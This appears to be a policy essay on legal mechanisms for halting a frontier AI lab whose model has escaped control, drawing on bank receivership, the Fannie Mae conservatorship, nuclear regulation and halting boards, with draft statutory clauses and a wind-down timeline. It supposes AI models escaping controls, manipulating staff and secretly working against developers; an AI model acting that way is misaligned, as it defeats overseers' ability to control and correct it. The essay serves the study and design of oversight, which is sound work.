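A bank receiver's job is to close a failed firm, and the job ends when the firm no longer exists. A government department given the same job for an AI project would gain standing by closing it, which would weaken the motives to keep the project running.

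### How the government closes a bank

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures Americans' bank deposits and normally acts as receiver when an insured bank fails. By law, once a bank's own capital falls to 2 percent of its assets, its regulator generally has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, unless it can justify another course. Regulators can also close a bank that hides its records or operates in an unsafe condition, even if it still has money.

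When a bank fails, the authority that chartered it closes it, usually on a Friday evening, and appoints the FDIC as receiver. The FDIC immediately takes on all the powers of the bank's directors and shareholders. The owners can challenge the appointment in court, but judges generally cannot suspend the receiver's work in the meantime.

The FDIC needs a failed bank's employees for a while, so it pays them to stay. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it offered the staff 45 days of work at one and a half times their normal pay. The FDIC can also cancel contracts it finds burdensome, and then owes the other party only for direct losses. If it cancels a lease, the landlord gets the rent due up to that point but nothing for the remaining years.

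The FDIC then looks for the option that costs its insurance fund least, which is normally a sale to another bank. If no buyer is ready, it can set up a temporary *bridge bank* for two years, with extensions of up to three more. In most of the roughly 500 bank closings since 2008, the FDIC sold the bank directly and needed no bridge. *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a policy proposal from the advocacy group New Consensus, counts more than 500 closings and wrongly describes all of them as weekend conversions to a bridge bank.

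Creditors get at least 90 days to file claims, and the FDIC has 180 days to decide each one. It pays depositors before other creditors, and shareholders last. Lawsuits and assets that are hard to sell can keep a receivership open for years after the last branch has been rebranded.

A receivership closes the company, but most of the business usually survives. Silicon Valley Bank's customers could use their accounts again on the Monday after it failed, and First Citizens Bank bought most of its business two weeks later. This is a good result for a bank because its loans are no more dangerous under a new owner. If a receiver similarly transferred an AI company's models and research staff to a competitor, the work would continue there.

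### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A conservator tries to save the company. The largest American example is the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, repackage them for investors and guarantee the payments. Private shareholders owned both companies until the housing crash. In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to oversee them, and that September the agency took control of both to prevent their collapse.

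The 2008 law allows the conservator to put the companies in "a sound and solvent condition", carry on their business, and "preserve and conserve" their assets. It sets no date for ending the conservatorship. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), shareholders challenged an agreement that sent nearly all of the companies' profits to the Treasury. The Supreme Court read the conservator's powers broadly, holding that it could act for the benefit of the public even when this was not best for the companies.

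Officials meant the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to be temporary. Susan Wachter, a professor at the Wharton School, doubts that anyone expected it to last 18 years (Delouya, 2026, *Trump administration’s plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie*). The companies stopped losing money long ago. In the first quarter of 2026 they earned a combined $7.3 billion, and Fannie Mae's net worth reached $112.7 billion (The MortgagePoint, 2026, *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Report Increases in Net Profits*).

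Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are hard to release from conservatorship partly because they are so important. KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026) puts their share of American home loans at roughly 70 percent, and successive governments have worried that a mistake would raise mortgage rates. In August 2025 the Trump administration planned to sell up to $30 billion of shares. Commercial Observer's *Multifamily Financing Market in Limbo Amid Fannie, Freddie Privatization Unknowns* (2026) cited an estimate of a one in three chance that the government would not finish privatizing the companies before Trump left office. Coen's *Why Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for the First Time Aren’t on* (2026) noted that new capital rules alone could delay an exit past January 2029. In June, Trump gave Bill Pulte, the head of the FHFA, a second job as acting director of national intelligence. By mid-November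 the privatization effort had collapsed, according to Pascus's *How the Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Privatization Fell Apart* (2026).

Each year, keeping control looked safer to officials than giving it up, which can explain this history even if none of them was greedy for power. Officials who kept an AI company's models running for hospitals and banks would face the same choice each year.

A conservator could in principle keep existing models in service without training new ones. But AI models, unlike mortgages, become obsolete when competitors offer something better, and customers leave. A duty to restore the company to health would therefore soon give the conservator a reason to train the next model.

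### Nuclear plants without a license

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 includes a takeover power that looks closer to the AI case, because regulators can revoke a nuclear plant's license on safety grounds. After a revocation, the government may take possession of the plant and run it for as long as "the public convenience and necessity" requires. It may also do so if its own production program needs the plant, which in 1954 mainly meant making material for bombs. The government pays the owner for the use. In cases of extreme importance to defense or public safety, officials can enter and operate a plant before the usual hearings.

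The government does not seem to have used this power on a commercial power plant, so nobody knows how long a takeover would last. But the wording implies that a plant can remain useful even if its owner is unfit. Officials who thought an AI company had been careless with a valuable technology could use a similar law to dismiss the managers and continue the research, as the critics predict.

The ordinary rules for retiring a nuclear reactor are a more useful model for someone who wants to halt an AI project. Owners must set aside money for dismantling the reactor while it still earns income. Once the owner certifies that the reactor has shut down permanently and the fuel has been removed, the license no longer permits operation. But even this can be reversed. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022, but the reactor was still there and a new owner wanted to run it, and in 2025 regulators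 allowed it to return to operating status.

### Proposals for AI companies

Few proposals from 2025 and 2026 apply receivership or conservatorship to AI, and no published plan seems to use either to halt AI development. The fullest proposal comes from New Consensus, which fears a financial crash more than a loss of control. The proposal would create a new agency, nicknamed FDIC-Tech, to take over insolvent AI companies whose services the economy cannot easily replace. The agency would place them in a conservatorship modeled on Fannie Mae's and convert frontier labs into public research institutes.

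Several details would make a halt harder. The converted institutes could not make mass layoffs, so the research teams would stay together. The agency could override a company's "kill switches" and forbid it to delete model weights. Academic researchers would get access to the weights under safety rules. An institute free of commercial pressure might put safety ahead of speed, as New Consensus expects, but it would still be a working frontier project with a public mission to advance science.

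Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, also plans for a crash. He opposes bailouts and wants Congress to turn abandoned data centers into a public cloud and keep funding AI research that serves the public. He points out that chipmakers and cloud companies are among the biggest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, so trouble at one company could spread quickly to the others. This is a reason to expect a rescue, because if closing a lab threatened its suppliers and their lenders, officials would face the same pressure that led them to preserve Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

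Bills in Congress focus on orders to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The company's managers would keep control of the weights, chips and staff, and nobody would be responsible for winding down the company.

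A receivership law for AI companies would also need a trigger other than insolvency. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most AI startups, with Anthropic a possible exception. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised far more than that. A frontier company could therefore be solvent when it lost control of its systems, and a law triggered only by insolvency would not apply. Congress could instead copy the banking rules on unsafe conditions and hidden records, and let officials act when a company can no longer control or account for the AI systems it runs.

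Bank regulators keep a planned closing secret so that depositors don't rush to withdraw their money. With advance notice, an AI company could move its models, which matter more than money. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on outside supervision of AI labs, warns that a lab facing a stop could restructure or move its work to another country. That warning concerns supervision by contract, which is why the paper concludes that the most powerful systems will need a statute. A statute would give officials no control over copies of a model already abroad, so they would still have to arrive without warning.

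### What a controller would find

*Controller* here means the official who closes the lab, since neither "receiver" nor "conservator" quite fits.

| Asset | Sell it? | Seal it? | Destroy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the model that escaped | No, because the buyer would have the same dangerous model | Yes, one copy as evidence | Yes, all other copies |
| Weights of older models | Easy, but a buyer could use them for research | Possible after the service ends | Yes, once customers have left |
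| Chips | Yes, after wiping them | Yes, but idle chips lose value | Possible but wasteful |
| Cloud contracts | Another customer could take them over | Paying for idle computers is expensive | Cancellation has the same effect |
| Training code and research results | No, because they would help someone rebuild the models | Yes | Yes, except what investigators need |
| Records of incidents | No | Secret parts only | No |
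| Staff knowledge | Staff can sell it themselves by changing jobs | Only through paid leave and confidentiality rules | No |
| Running services | Customers can move to a competitor | No | Yes, after notice |

The controller can easily destroy a model's weights only while it knows where all the copies are. It cannot know this once the company has published the weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, so a wind-down works best on models whose weights are unpublished.

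Computing contracts would probably be the largest cost. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. If that non-cancellable share, about $414 billion, were paid evenly, 180 days would cost about $20 billion, though the payments probably start lower and grow. A controller with the FDIC's power over leases could still cancel most of these contracts and leave the loss with the cloud companies, which would then rent the chips to somebody else, most likely another AI company.

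Keeping the researchers away from competitors would cost less. Paying 500 of them $1 million each to do no frontier work for a year would cost $500 million. They would have to agree to it, because California, where many of them work, does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

Frontier AI companies could pay into a fund for wind-downs. An article in Lawfare proposes a similar arrangement for catastrophes, in which the other frontier companies would cover whatever the responsible company cannot pay, in proportion to their own riskiness, as banks do through FDIC premiums. Without a wind-down fund, whoever took control of the lab would depend on income from its models, and would have a reason to keep selling access to them.

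### A wind-down in 180 days

Suppose Congress has passed the necessary law, and an AI company's newest model has escaped its controls. Only the company's staff were using that model, while customers use older models that have caused no serious trouble.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, March 5, 2027 | The controller takes over in the evening, stops all training and automated research, changes every password and closes outside connections except those that serve customers |
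| 3 | Monday, March 8 | Customers learn that the service will end on June 30, and staff receive offers of extra pay to stay through the closing |
| 14 | Friday, March 19 | Engineers finish a list of all known copies of the weights, and cloud companies confirm in writing which copies they hold |
| 31 | Monday, April 5 | The service stops taking new customers, and hospitals, utilities and government agencies submit plans for replacing it |
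| 60 | Tuesday, May 4 | Investigators finish their first examination of the escaped model, a court takes custody of one sealed copy, and the controller cancels leases on chips that nobody needs |
| 90 | Thursday, June 3 | The service goes off for one day, so that customers can find out what still depends on it |
| 117 | Wednesday, June 30 | Ordinary service ends, and a few customers whose work protects lives get 33 more days |
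| 150 | Monday, August 2 | All service ends, and engineers start wiping the remaining computers |
| 180 | Wednesday, September 1 | The controller certifies that no known weights remain outside the court's custody, publishes a final report and loses all authority over the models |

Customers would be the main reason to delay a full wind-down, because they would lose access to all of the company's models and have to move to a competitor. By contrast, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government's June 2026 order cut off only two of Anthropic's models, and access returned on July 1.

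Customers who change suppliers may also have to change how they work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the people who campaigned against OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, argues that habits built around one model may not transfer to another that can do the same tasks. It cites research on ordinary software that recommends warning developers early and telling them about alternatives before an old version disappears. For these reasons, the customers in this example learn on the first Monday about the closing.

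A replacement can also answer every request and still be wrong more often than the original. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on companies that depend on AI, recommends that they decide in advance how many errors they can tolerate and switch to a fallback if errors exceed that limit. A hospital that had set a limit could test a competitor's model in April and know by June whether to trust it, while a hospital without one would probably ask for an extension.

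The controller would have to weigh these requests against the danger of keeping the models online. For almost five months, engineers would have the weights on working computers, and someone could steal them or restart the research. If the escaped model were also the one that customers used, the controller would have to end the service on the first night, despite the disruption to customers.

The 180 days would be too short to settle every debt. Under the banking timetable, a creditor who filed on the 90th day might not get a decision until the 270th. But paying creditors doesn't require access to the models, so a separate office could finish that work after the controller left.

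### The duty to sell

Bank law requires the FDIC to dispose of a failed bank's assets in a way that "maximizes the net present value return". If Congress applied the same wording to AI labs, the controller would have to seek the highest bidder for the weights, who might well be a competitor. Ordinary bankruptcy has the same problem. New Consensus fears that a bankruptcy court would sell the weights cheaply to a foreign government or a large domestic company, though the government can already block many sales to foreign buyers.

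A law meant to produce a halt would need wording such as this:

> The controller may not sell, license or transfer model weights, or any record that would help someone reproduce them. Any duty to maximize the value of the company's assets does not apply to these weights and records.

The owners would probably demand compensation. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court let Virginia cut down diseased cedar trees to protect nearby apple orchards without paying for the trees' value. The government could argue that a model nobody can control is a similar danger. Later courts have protected owners more, and the older models, which had caused no trouble, would be harder to compare to diseased trees. If the government had to pay the market price for everything it destroyed, Congress might prefer to sell the models instead.

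### Evidence and destruction

Investigators need the escaped model to find out why it escaped, and people it harmed may need it for their lawsuits. Managers who want to hide their mistakes have a reason to delete it. New Consensus is right that a controller must be able to forbid deletion in the first days, but it makes the ban permanent, which is a mistake if the goal is a halt.

American regulators have ordered companies to delete AI models before. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Those models were small, and the regulator did not need them to investigate an escape. A frontier model would need both kinds of order, one after the other:

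> For the first 60 days, nobody may delete model weights or records. By the 60th day, the controller shall deliver one encrypted copy of each model under investigation to the court. By the 180th day, the controller shall destroy all other copies. Investigators may run the court's copy only with the court's permission, on computers with no outside connection, and may not use it to develop AI. The court shall destroy its copy after three years unless a pending case requires it.

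The exception for pending cases is a weakness because a lawsuit can last a decade. A single sealed copy is still much less dangerous than a working project, since the court has neither the chips nor the researchers to improve it. Researchers could rebuild a similar model from the training code, so the destruction deadline would have to cover the code too.

### A controller who stays

The FHFA needed no new permission to remain in charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac year after year. A better law would make an extension harder to get than an ending:

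> The controller's authority ends on the 180th day, and only an act of Congress may extend it. After that day, nobody may resume training or research with the company's models or research records. The court shall complete any destruction that remains unfinished.

The second sentence matters most because, if the law only removed the controller, the company would return to its owners, who could restart the work. Under this wording, officials would also gain nothing by working slowly, since they lose access to the models whether or not they have finished. A later Congress could still repeal these provisions, but it would have to do so in public.

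Even a clearly worded law may need someone to enforce it. Federal law bars the director of the FHFA from holding any office at Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, yet Pulte, the director, made himself chairman of both, as KIOS reported. The agency says he had the legal authority to do so. The 2008 law also prevents courts from restraining most of what the agency does as conservator. An AI law should therefore let employees, creditors and state attorneys general sue a controller who misses a deadline, and let judges order the lab's computers shut down.

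### Claims from other agencies

The Pentagon or an intelligence agency might ask for the models before the controller could destroy them. New Consensus proposes that the president use the Defense Production Act to assign a failing company's computers and intellectual property to FDIC-Tech. If the act allows that, it presumably also allows the president to assign them to the Pentagon.

Part of the answer could come from Anthropic's draft AI bill, though the company wrote it for a different purpose. Under the draft, only a federal judge could suspend a dangerous model, at the Commerce Department's request, and no other agency could halt a model's development or use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Safety advocates objected that this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and the company promised a revision, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise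 its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported. A wind-down law could turn the clause around and exclude other agencies from running the models:

> Notwithstanding the Defense Production Act or any other law, no department, agency or contractor may acquire, copy or operate the company's models or research records. This section has no classified exceptions.

The last sentence is there because, when Total Information Awareness closed, a classified annex let intelligence agencies keep some of the tools. The controller would not be able to physically reach a copy that an agency already had on its own network, so the March inventory would have to include government computers.

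Security officials would object that they were losing a tool they used every day. That objection is weaker if they have other suppliers. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight companies in its classified systems, none of them Anthropic. If the government were closing all the frontier companies at once, there would be no other domestic supplier. Congress might then let agencies keep some older models for a fixed period, and the controller would have to make sure nobody used them to build new ones.

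## Separating the power to halt from the power to operate

A wind-down law makes the controller of an AI lab leave, so that he or she can't restart it. But the government may want to keep a seized project to run its older models or to study the model that escaped. Someone then has to make sure the dangerous work doesn't resume, and the officials who run the project are a poor choice because they gain if it does.

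Under the *separation principle*, whoever can halt a project must not run it, profit from it or take orders from people who do. A receiver's duty to close a firm changes what the person in charge wants, whereas the separation principle is based on the assumption that the operator will want to continue, so someone else decides whether to halt.

Giving a separate body the power to halt the project counters premise 2, that officials gain more from running the project than from closing it, but only the part about the department's own interests. A body that gained nothing from the project would stop it on weaker evidence that a rival was holding back than the department would need. Its members would still fear losing to China, and might choose to race for that reason.

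A separate body could also weaken premise 5 if its members could read the project's secret records. It could weaken premise 6 by adding a new way to stop a state program. It would not change what the state inherits, how fast a state project can move, or how Beijing interprets the seizure. If its authority covered only the state project, the remaining private companies could continue their work.

Congress could create such a body without taking over any company, and the body would then not have to restrain a government operator. Anyone who accepts the critics' argument has reason to try this before a takeover. A takeover would also give the government physical control of the computers, but that matters mainly if the company's managers would defy an order or could no longer carry one out.

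### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

In 1954 Congress put the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made the country's bombs, in charge of both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Experts working for the commission estimated in the mid-1960s that the worst reactor accident might kill 45,000 people, but the commission did not release their work until 1973. At public hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted whether the emergency cooling systems in new reactors would work.

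Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974. Its regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and most of the rest went to a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

The NRC has used its power to stop reactors. In March 1979 it ordered five plants to shut down because of an error in calculating how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake. The old commission probably would not have closed five plants at once over such an error. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

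But separation did not remove the old habits immediately. After the Three Mile Island accident, which happened two weeks after the five closures, a presidential commission found that the promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work. A worse lapse came in 2001, when NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole through the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining. Although the NRC did not own the plant or sell its electricity, its inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

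Supporters of nuclear power have the opposite complaint, that regulators will refuse too much because they get blamed for accidents but get no credit for electricity. The NRC approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that. A regulator with this bias would be an advantage for someone who wants a halt to last.

The 1974 law mostly excluded nuclear weapons plants, so the government continued to judge the safety of its own weapons work, including at Hanford and Rocky Flats. A state-run AI project would be more like those plants than like a private power station.

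### A board that can only recommend

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the weapons plants. The president appoints up to five experts with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Energy Department must let the board into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but need not accept them.

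The department has accepted most of the board's recommendations, so the board has had some influence without any power to give orders. But when the department rejected a recommendation about the tritium plants at Savannah River in 2019, the board could do little except repeat it. In 2018, the department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to sites and documents, and Congress had to amend the law to restore that access.

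The board's chairman proposed abolishing it in 2017, in a private letter to the White House. A small agency that only gives advice is easy to describe as a waste of money, particularly when nothing has gone wrong recently.

### Officers who can destroy a rocket

When a rocket takes off from Cape Canaveral, a range safety officer who works for the military, not the rocket's builder, can destroy it. In July 1962 the rocket carrying Mariner 1, a spacecraft bound for Venus, went off course. The officer destroyed it about five minutes after launch, a few seconds before the upper stage would have separated, after which he could not have destroyed it. Even the space shuttle's boosters carried explosives for this purpose. After *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, the range safety officer destroyed both boosters while they were still flying.

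Range safety officers at rocket launches are the clearest example of this separation, and the arrangement works unusually well. They decide before launch which areas a rocket must not threaten, and they have their own tracking data. They do not need to know how to design a rocket, and nobody expects them to weigh the value of the payload.

An AI board would have no such map. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much outside the test's specific settings. Range officers also decide in seconds, before anyone can lobby them, and a halt destroys the rocket, whereas an AI board would have to defend a halt for years.

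On many launches, computers now decide whether to destroy the rocket, following rules that people approved in advance. An automatic halt needs as much testing as the machine it is supposed to stop. When SpaceX's first full Starship rocket lost control in April 2023, its automatic system fired the explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up.

### The argument for inspectors who operate

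The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which the State Department published in March 1946, rejected separating the power to halt from the power to operate. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, had asked a group led by David Lilienthal how to control atomic energy internationally. Oppenheimer was the group's most influential member. The group first considered letting each country run its own plants under foreign inspection and concluded that this would fail.

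The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's main objection to relying on inspection was that inspectors who only policed other people's work would fall behind. They would not know about new methods until someone used them to cheat, and able scientists would not want the job. The report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants and do its own research. Its staff would understand the danger because they worked with it every day.

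Nobody tried the plan. The United States presented a revised version to the United Nations that June, but the Soviet Union opposed it and the talks ended without agreement. Later experience partly supports the group's pessimism about inspections. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear site without discovering the secret weapons program there.

Those inspectors were visiting a hostile government that chose what to show them. A domestic board could have a legal right to enter every room of a state project and read every file, so understanding the work would be harder than finding it. The board could hire researchers from the frontier companies and replace them every few years, before their knowledge went out of date. That would partly solve the problem, although during a long halt few people anywhere would have recent experience.

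Acheson and Lilienthal's group also made an argument that helps the other side. If only the international authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mining would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to guess at its purpose. Likewise, during a complete halt on frontier training, any large training run is a violation, even if inspectors cannot tell whether the model is dangerous. A board's ignorance is therefore a bigger handicap when it decides whether to order or lift a halt than when it enforces one.

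### A binding board for a state AI project

Unlike the weapons board, the expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes for a national AI project would make decisions that bind the project. Its members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as the project's contractors.

The project would need the board's permission at several points, including before and after pretraining, before staff use a new model for research, and before a model gets access to more systems or computers. Each time, the technical staff would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary.

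The project would also define pause thresholds, meaning abilities that no model may have until safeguards are in place. One example is the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon from beginning to end. Staff would have to report weaker versions of these abilities to give the board some warning.

Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as any worker at a Toyota plant can stop the assembly line. They would call a designated colleague, who would carry out the order without seeking further approval. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might then have to justify the stop in writing within an hour. The president could also order a halt, but the order would have to go through the same colleague because the data center would have no outside connection.

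The plan requires more senior approval the longer a stop lasts, which suggests that the run could resume if nobody senior acted. But it also requires a safety case before training resumes, and it doesn't specify which rule prevails. A law would have to make clear that the safety case requirement does, or managers could end a stop by not responding.

The plan would also let researchers who disagreed with a safety decision appeal to a panel, ideally of experts outside their chain of command. They could do so anonymously through a representative. The team that estimated the chance of catastrophe would have no part in deciding what to do about it.

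Hastings-Woodhouse designed this arrangement for a project that intends to build human-level AI before America's rivals do. The board is meant to slow the race when it becomes too dangerous, so its members would be opposing the project's declared purpose each time they said no. If the government seized a project to stop AI, the same board would have an easier job, because saying no would serve the declared purpose.

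### The off switch

The *off switch* that Barnett and Scher propose includes legal and institutional means of halting AI development as well as technical ones. They want governments to build it before agreeing on whether to use it. They think even people who doubt that AI will escape human control should want it, since being able to monitor and restrict AI would also help against terrorism.

Unlike a board, the off switch is a capability that somebody has to hold. If the American government alone held it, officials who wanted to race could leave it unused. Sharing it among countries, as Barnett and Scher propose, would take part of the decision away from whoever runs the American project. Their research agenda leaves open how to get governments to agree to this and how to monitor computers well enough to enforce a halt.

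One possible component is hardware that can enforce a halt. The RAND Corporation has studied chips that need a license to run and, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, concluded that they are feasible but could take several years to develop and deploy. If the licenses expired every few months, a project would stop unless someone renewed them. The chips already in data centers would not have this feature.

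### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. These evaluators could watch a model in training, question staff and check whether the company kept its safety commitments, but neither promise gave them the power to stop anything.

Anthropic chose Accenture first for embedded evaluation. It said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, and admitted that there were no standards for evaluators' access or reports. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued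 against such commercial ties. Accenture clearly fails the part of the separation principle that concerns profit.

The next dispute was about what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that on October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over this because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its talks. Ten days later, it gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public. METR still has no access to customer data or the design of the models.

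Redactions can still matter a great deal. When METR published its estimate of Anthropic's pace in November, in a review that began before the new program, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot and made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying this was partly because the details could show others how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them from the public, but a body deciding whether to order a halt would need them.

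OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named four assessors.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months, and OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo can publish it, unless Apollo can prove it independently |
| METR | Look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first, with a broader review of monitoring still under discussion |
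| Transluce | Check the quality of OpenAI's own tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyze the inner workings of models in training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the staff's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good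 Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the studies but notes that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

METR's access at Anthropic is the best of these arrangements, and a body with the power to halt the project could copy much of it. But each company invited its evaluators and could stop inviting them. After a takeover, the officials in charge would decide whether to keep inviting them.

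### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress's standard way of protecting a body like Hastings-Woodhouse's board was to give its members fixed terms and forbid the president to fire them without good cause. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Constitution does not allow this protection for the Federal Trade Commission, overruling a 1935 precedent on which dozens of agencies had relied.

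Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), executive power includes making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them in the government's name. A board that could order a private AI company to stop would almost certainly be exercising executive power. If the board could halt only the government's own project, it might argue that it wasn't acting against a private party, but judges would probably find the president's claim to control his own project even stronger.

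That same day, however, the Court ruled against Trump's attempt to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the decision narrow and stresses that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. Under either reading, a new AI board would have no history to justify protecting its members from removal.

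The ruling weakens the NRC as a precedent too. Trump had already fired one of its commissioners in June 2025, a month after ordering the agency to approve reactors faster. A president who wants more reactors can probably now replace the commissioners who decide whether reactors are safe, which is close to the arrangement Congress ended in 1974.

Congress could look for people the president cannot fire to hold the power to halt. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may establish independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Such an agency could inspect an AI project and report to Congress, but it could not order a halt, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Federal judges serve for life, and Congress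 could require the operator to get a judge's permission before restarting, much as police need a warrant, though judges would know less about AI than any other candidate.

The president also does not control state officials. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. But states have much less power over the federal government's own operations, so a takeover could put the project out of California's reach.

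### A checklist for the halting body

These precedents suggest six requirements. The table tests each against four ways a halt could fail. Officials might claim an emergency, the operator might win the body over, its members might not understand the danger, or the president might order them to give way.

| Requirement | Claimed emergency | Capture | Ignorance | Presidential control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
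| Expert members from both parties, with Senate consent and a ban on later jobs with the operator | Little help | Helps | Helps | Weak, since the president can probably fire them |
| Access to all staff, records and computers | Helps members check the claim | Little help | Strong | Weak if the president can cut off access |
| A budget the operator does not control | Little help | Helps | Helps, by paying for experts | Weak |
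| Automatic triggers for a stop | Strong at first | Strong until someone loosens them | Weak against new dangers | Strong until someone loosens them |
| A stop that lasts until the body gives permission | Strong | Weak, since a captured body can give permission | Strong, because doubt prolongs the stop | Fairly strong |
| No right to use the models | Little help | Strong | Slight harm, since members get less practice | Little help |

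The fifth requirement does the most after *Slaughter*. Suppose a board of five must vote to *stop* a project. A president who wants the work to continue can fire the members who would vote for a stop. If the board must instead vote to *allow* the work, firing members gains the president nothing, because an empty board cannot give permission. The Congressional Research Service lists minimum attendance and supermajority votes among the tools Congress still has. A law could combine them:

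> Nobody may spend money from any source on training or research that would make the project's models more capable unless four of the board's five members have approved it within the past 90 days. Acting members may not vote. No more than three members may belong to one party.

If the president fired the two members from the other party, three would remain, one too few to approve anything. Replacements would need the Senate's consent. A president whose party controlled the Senate could still fill the seats with people who belonged to the other party in name only, so these rules are a serious obstacle but not a complete defense. He might also argue that the law interferes with his command of the military, and no court has decided a case like that.

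The president should be able to order a stop at any hour without anyone else's approval, since a mistaken stop can be reversed. A restart without the board's approval should require an act of Congress. Congress is usually slow, but it declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, so it could act quickly in an emergency that most members believed was real.

A separate budget does not fully protect an agency if the president can choose its head. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, so Congress cannot cut off its funding through the yearly budget. But in February 2025 its acting director, whom Trump had chosen, declined to draw any money for the next quarter.

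Automatic triggers would have helped at OpenAI, where monitoring raised an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face but staff advised against stopping. Such triggers also cause false alarms. Suppose 5 percent of training runs are dangerous, and a trigger stops 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the safe ones. It would stop 14 percent of all runs, and about two thirds of those stops would be unnecessary. Managers would soon ask for a higher threshold, so the board should set it rather than the operator.

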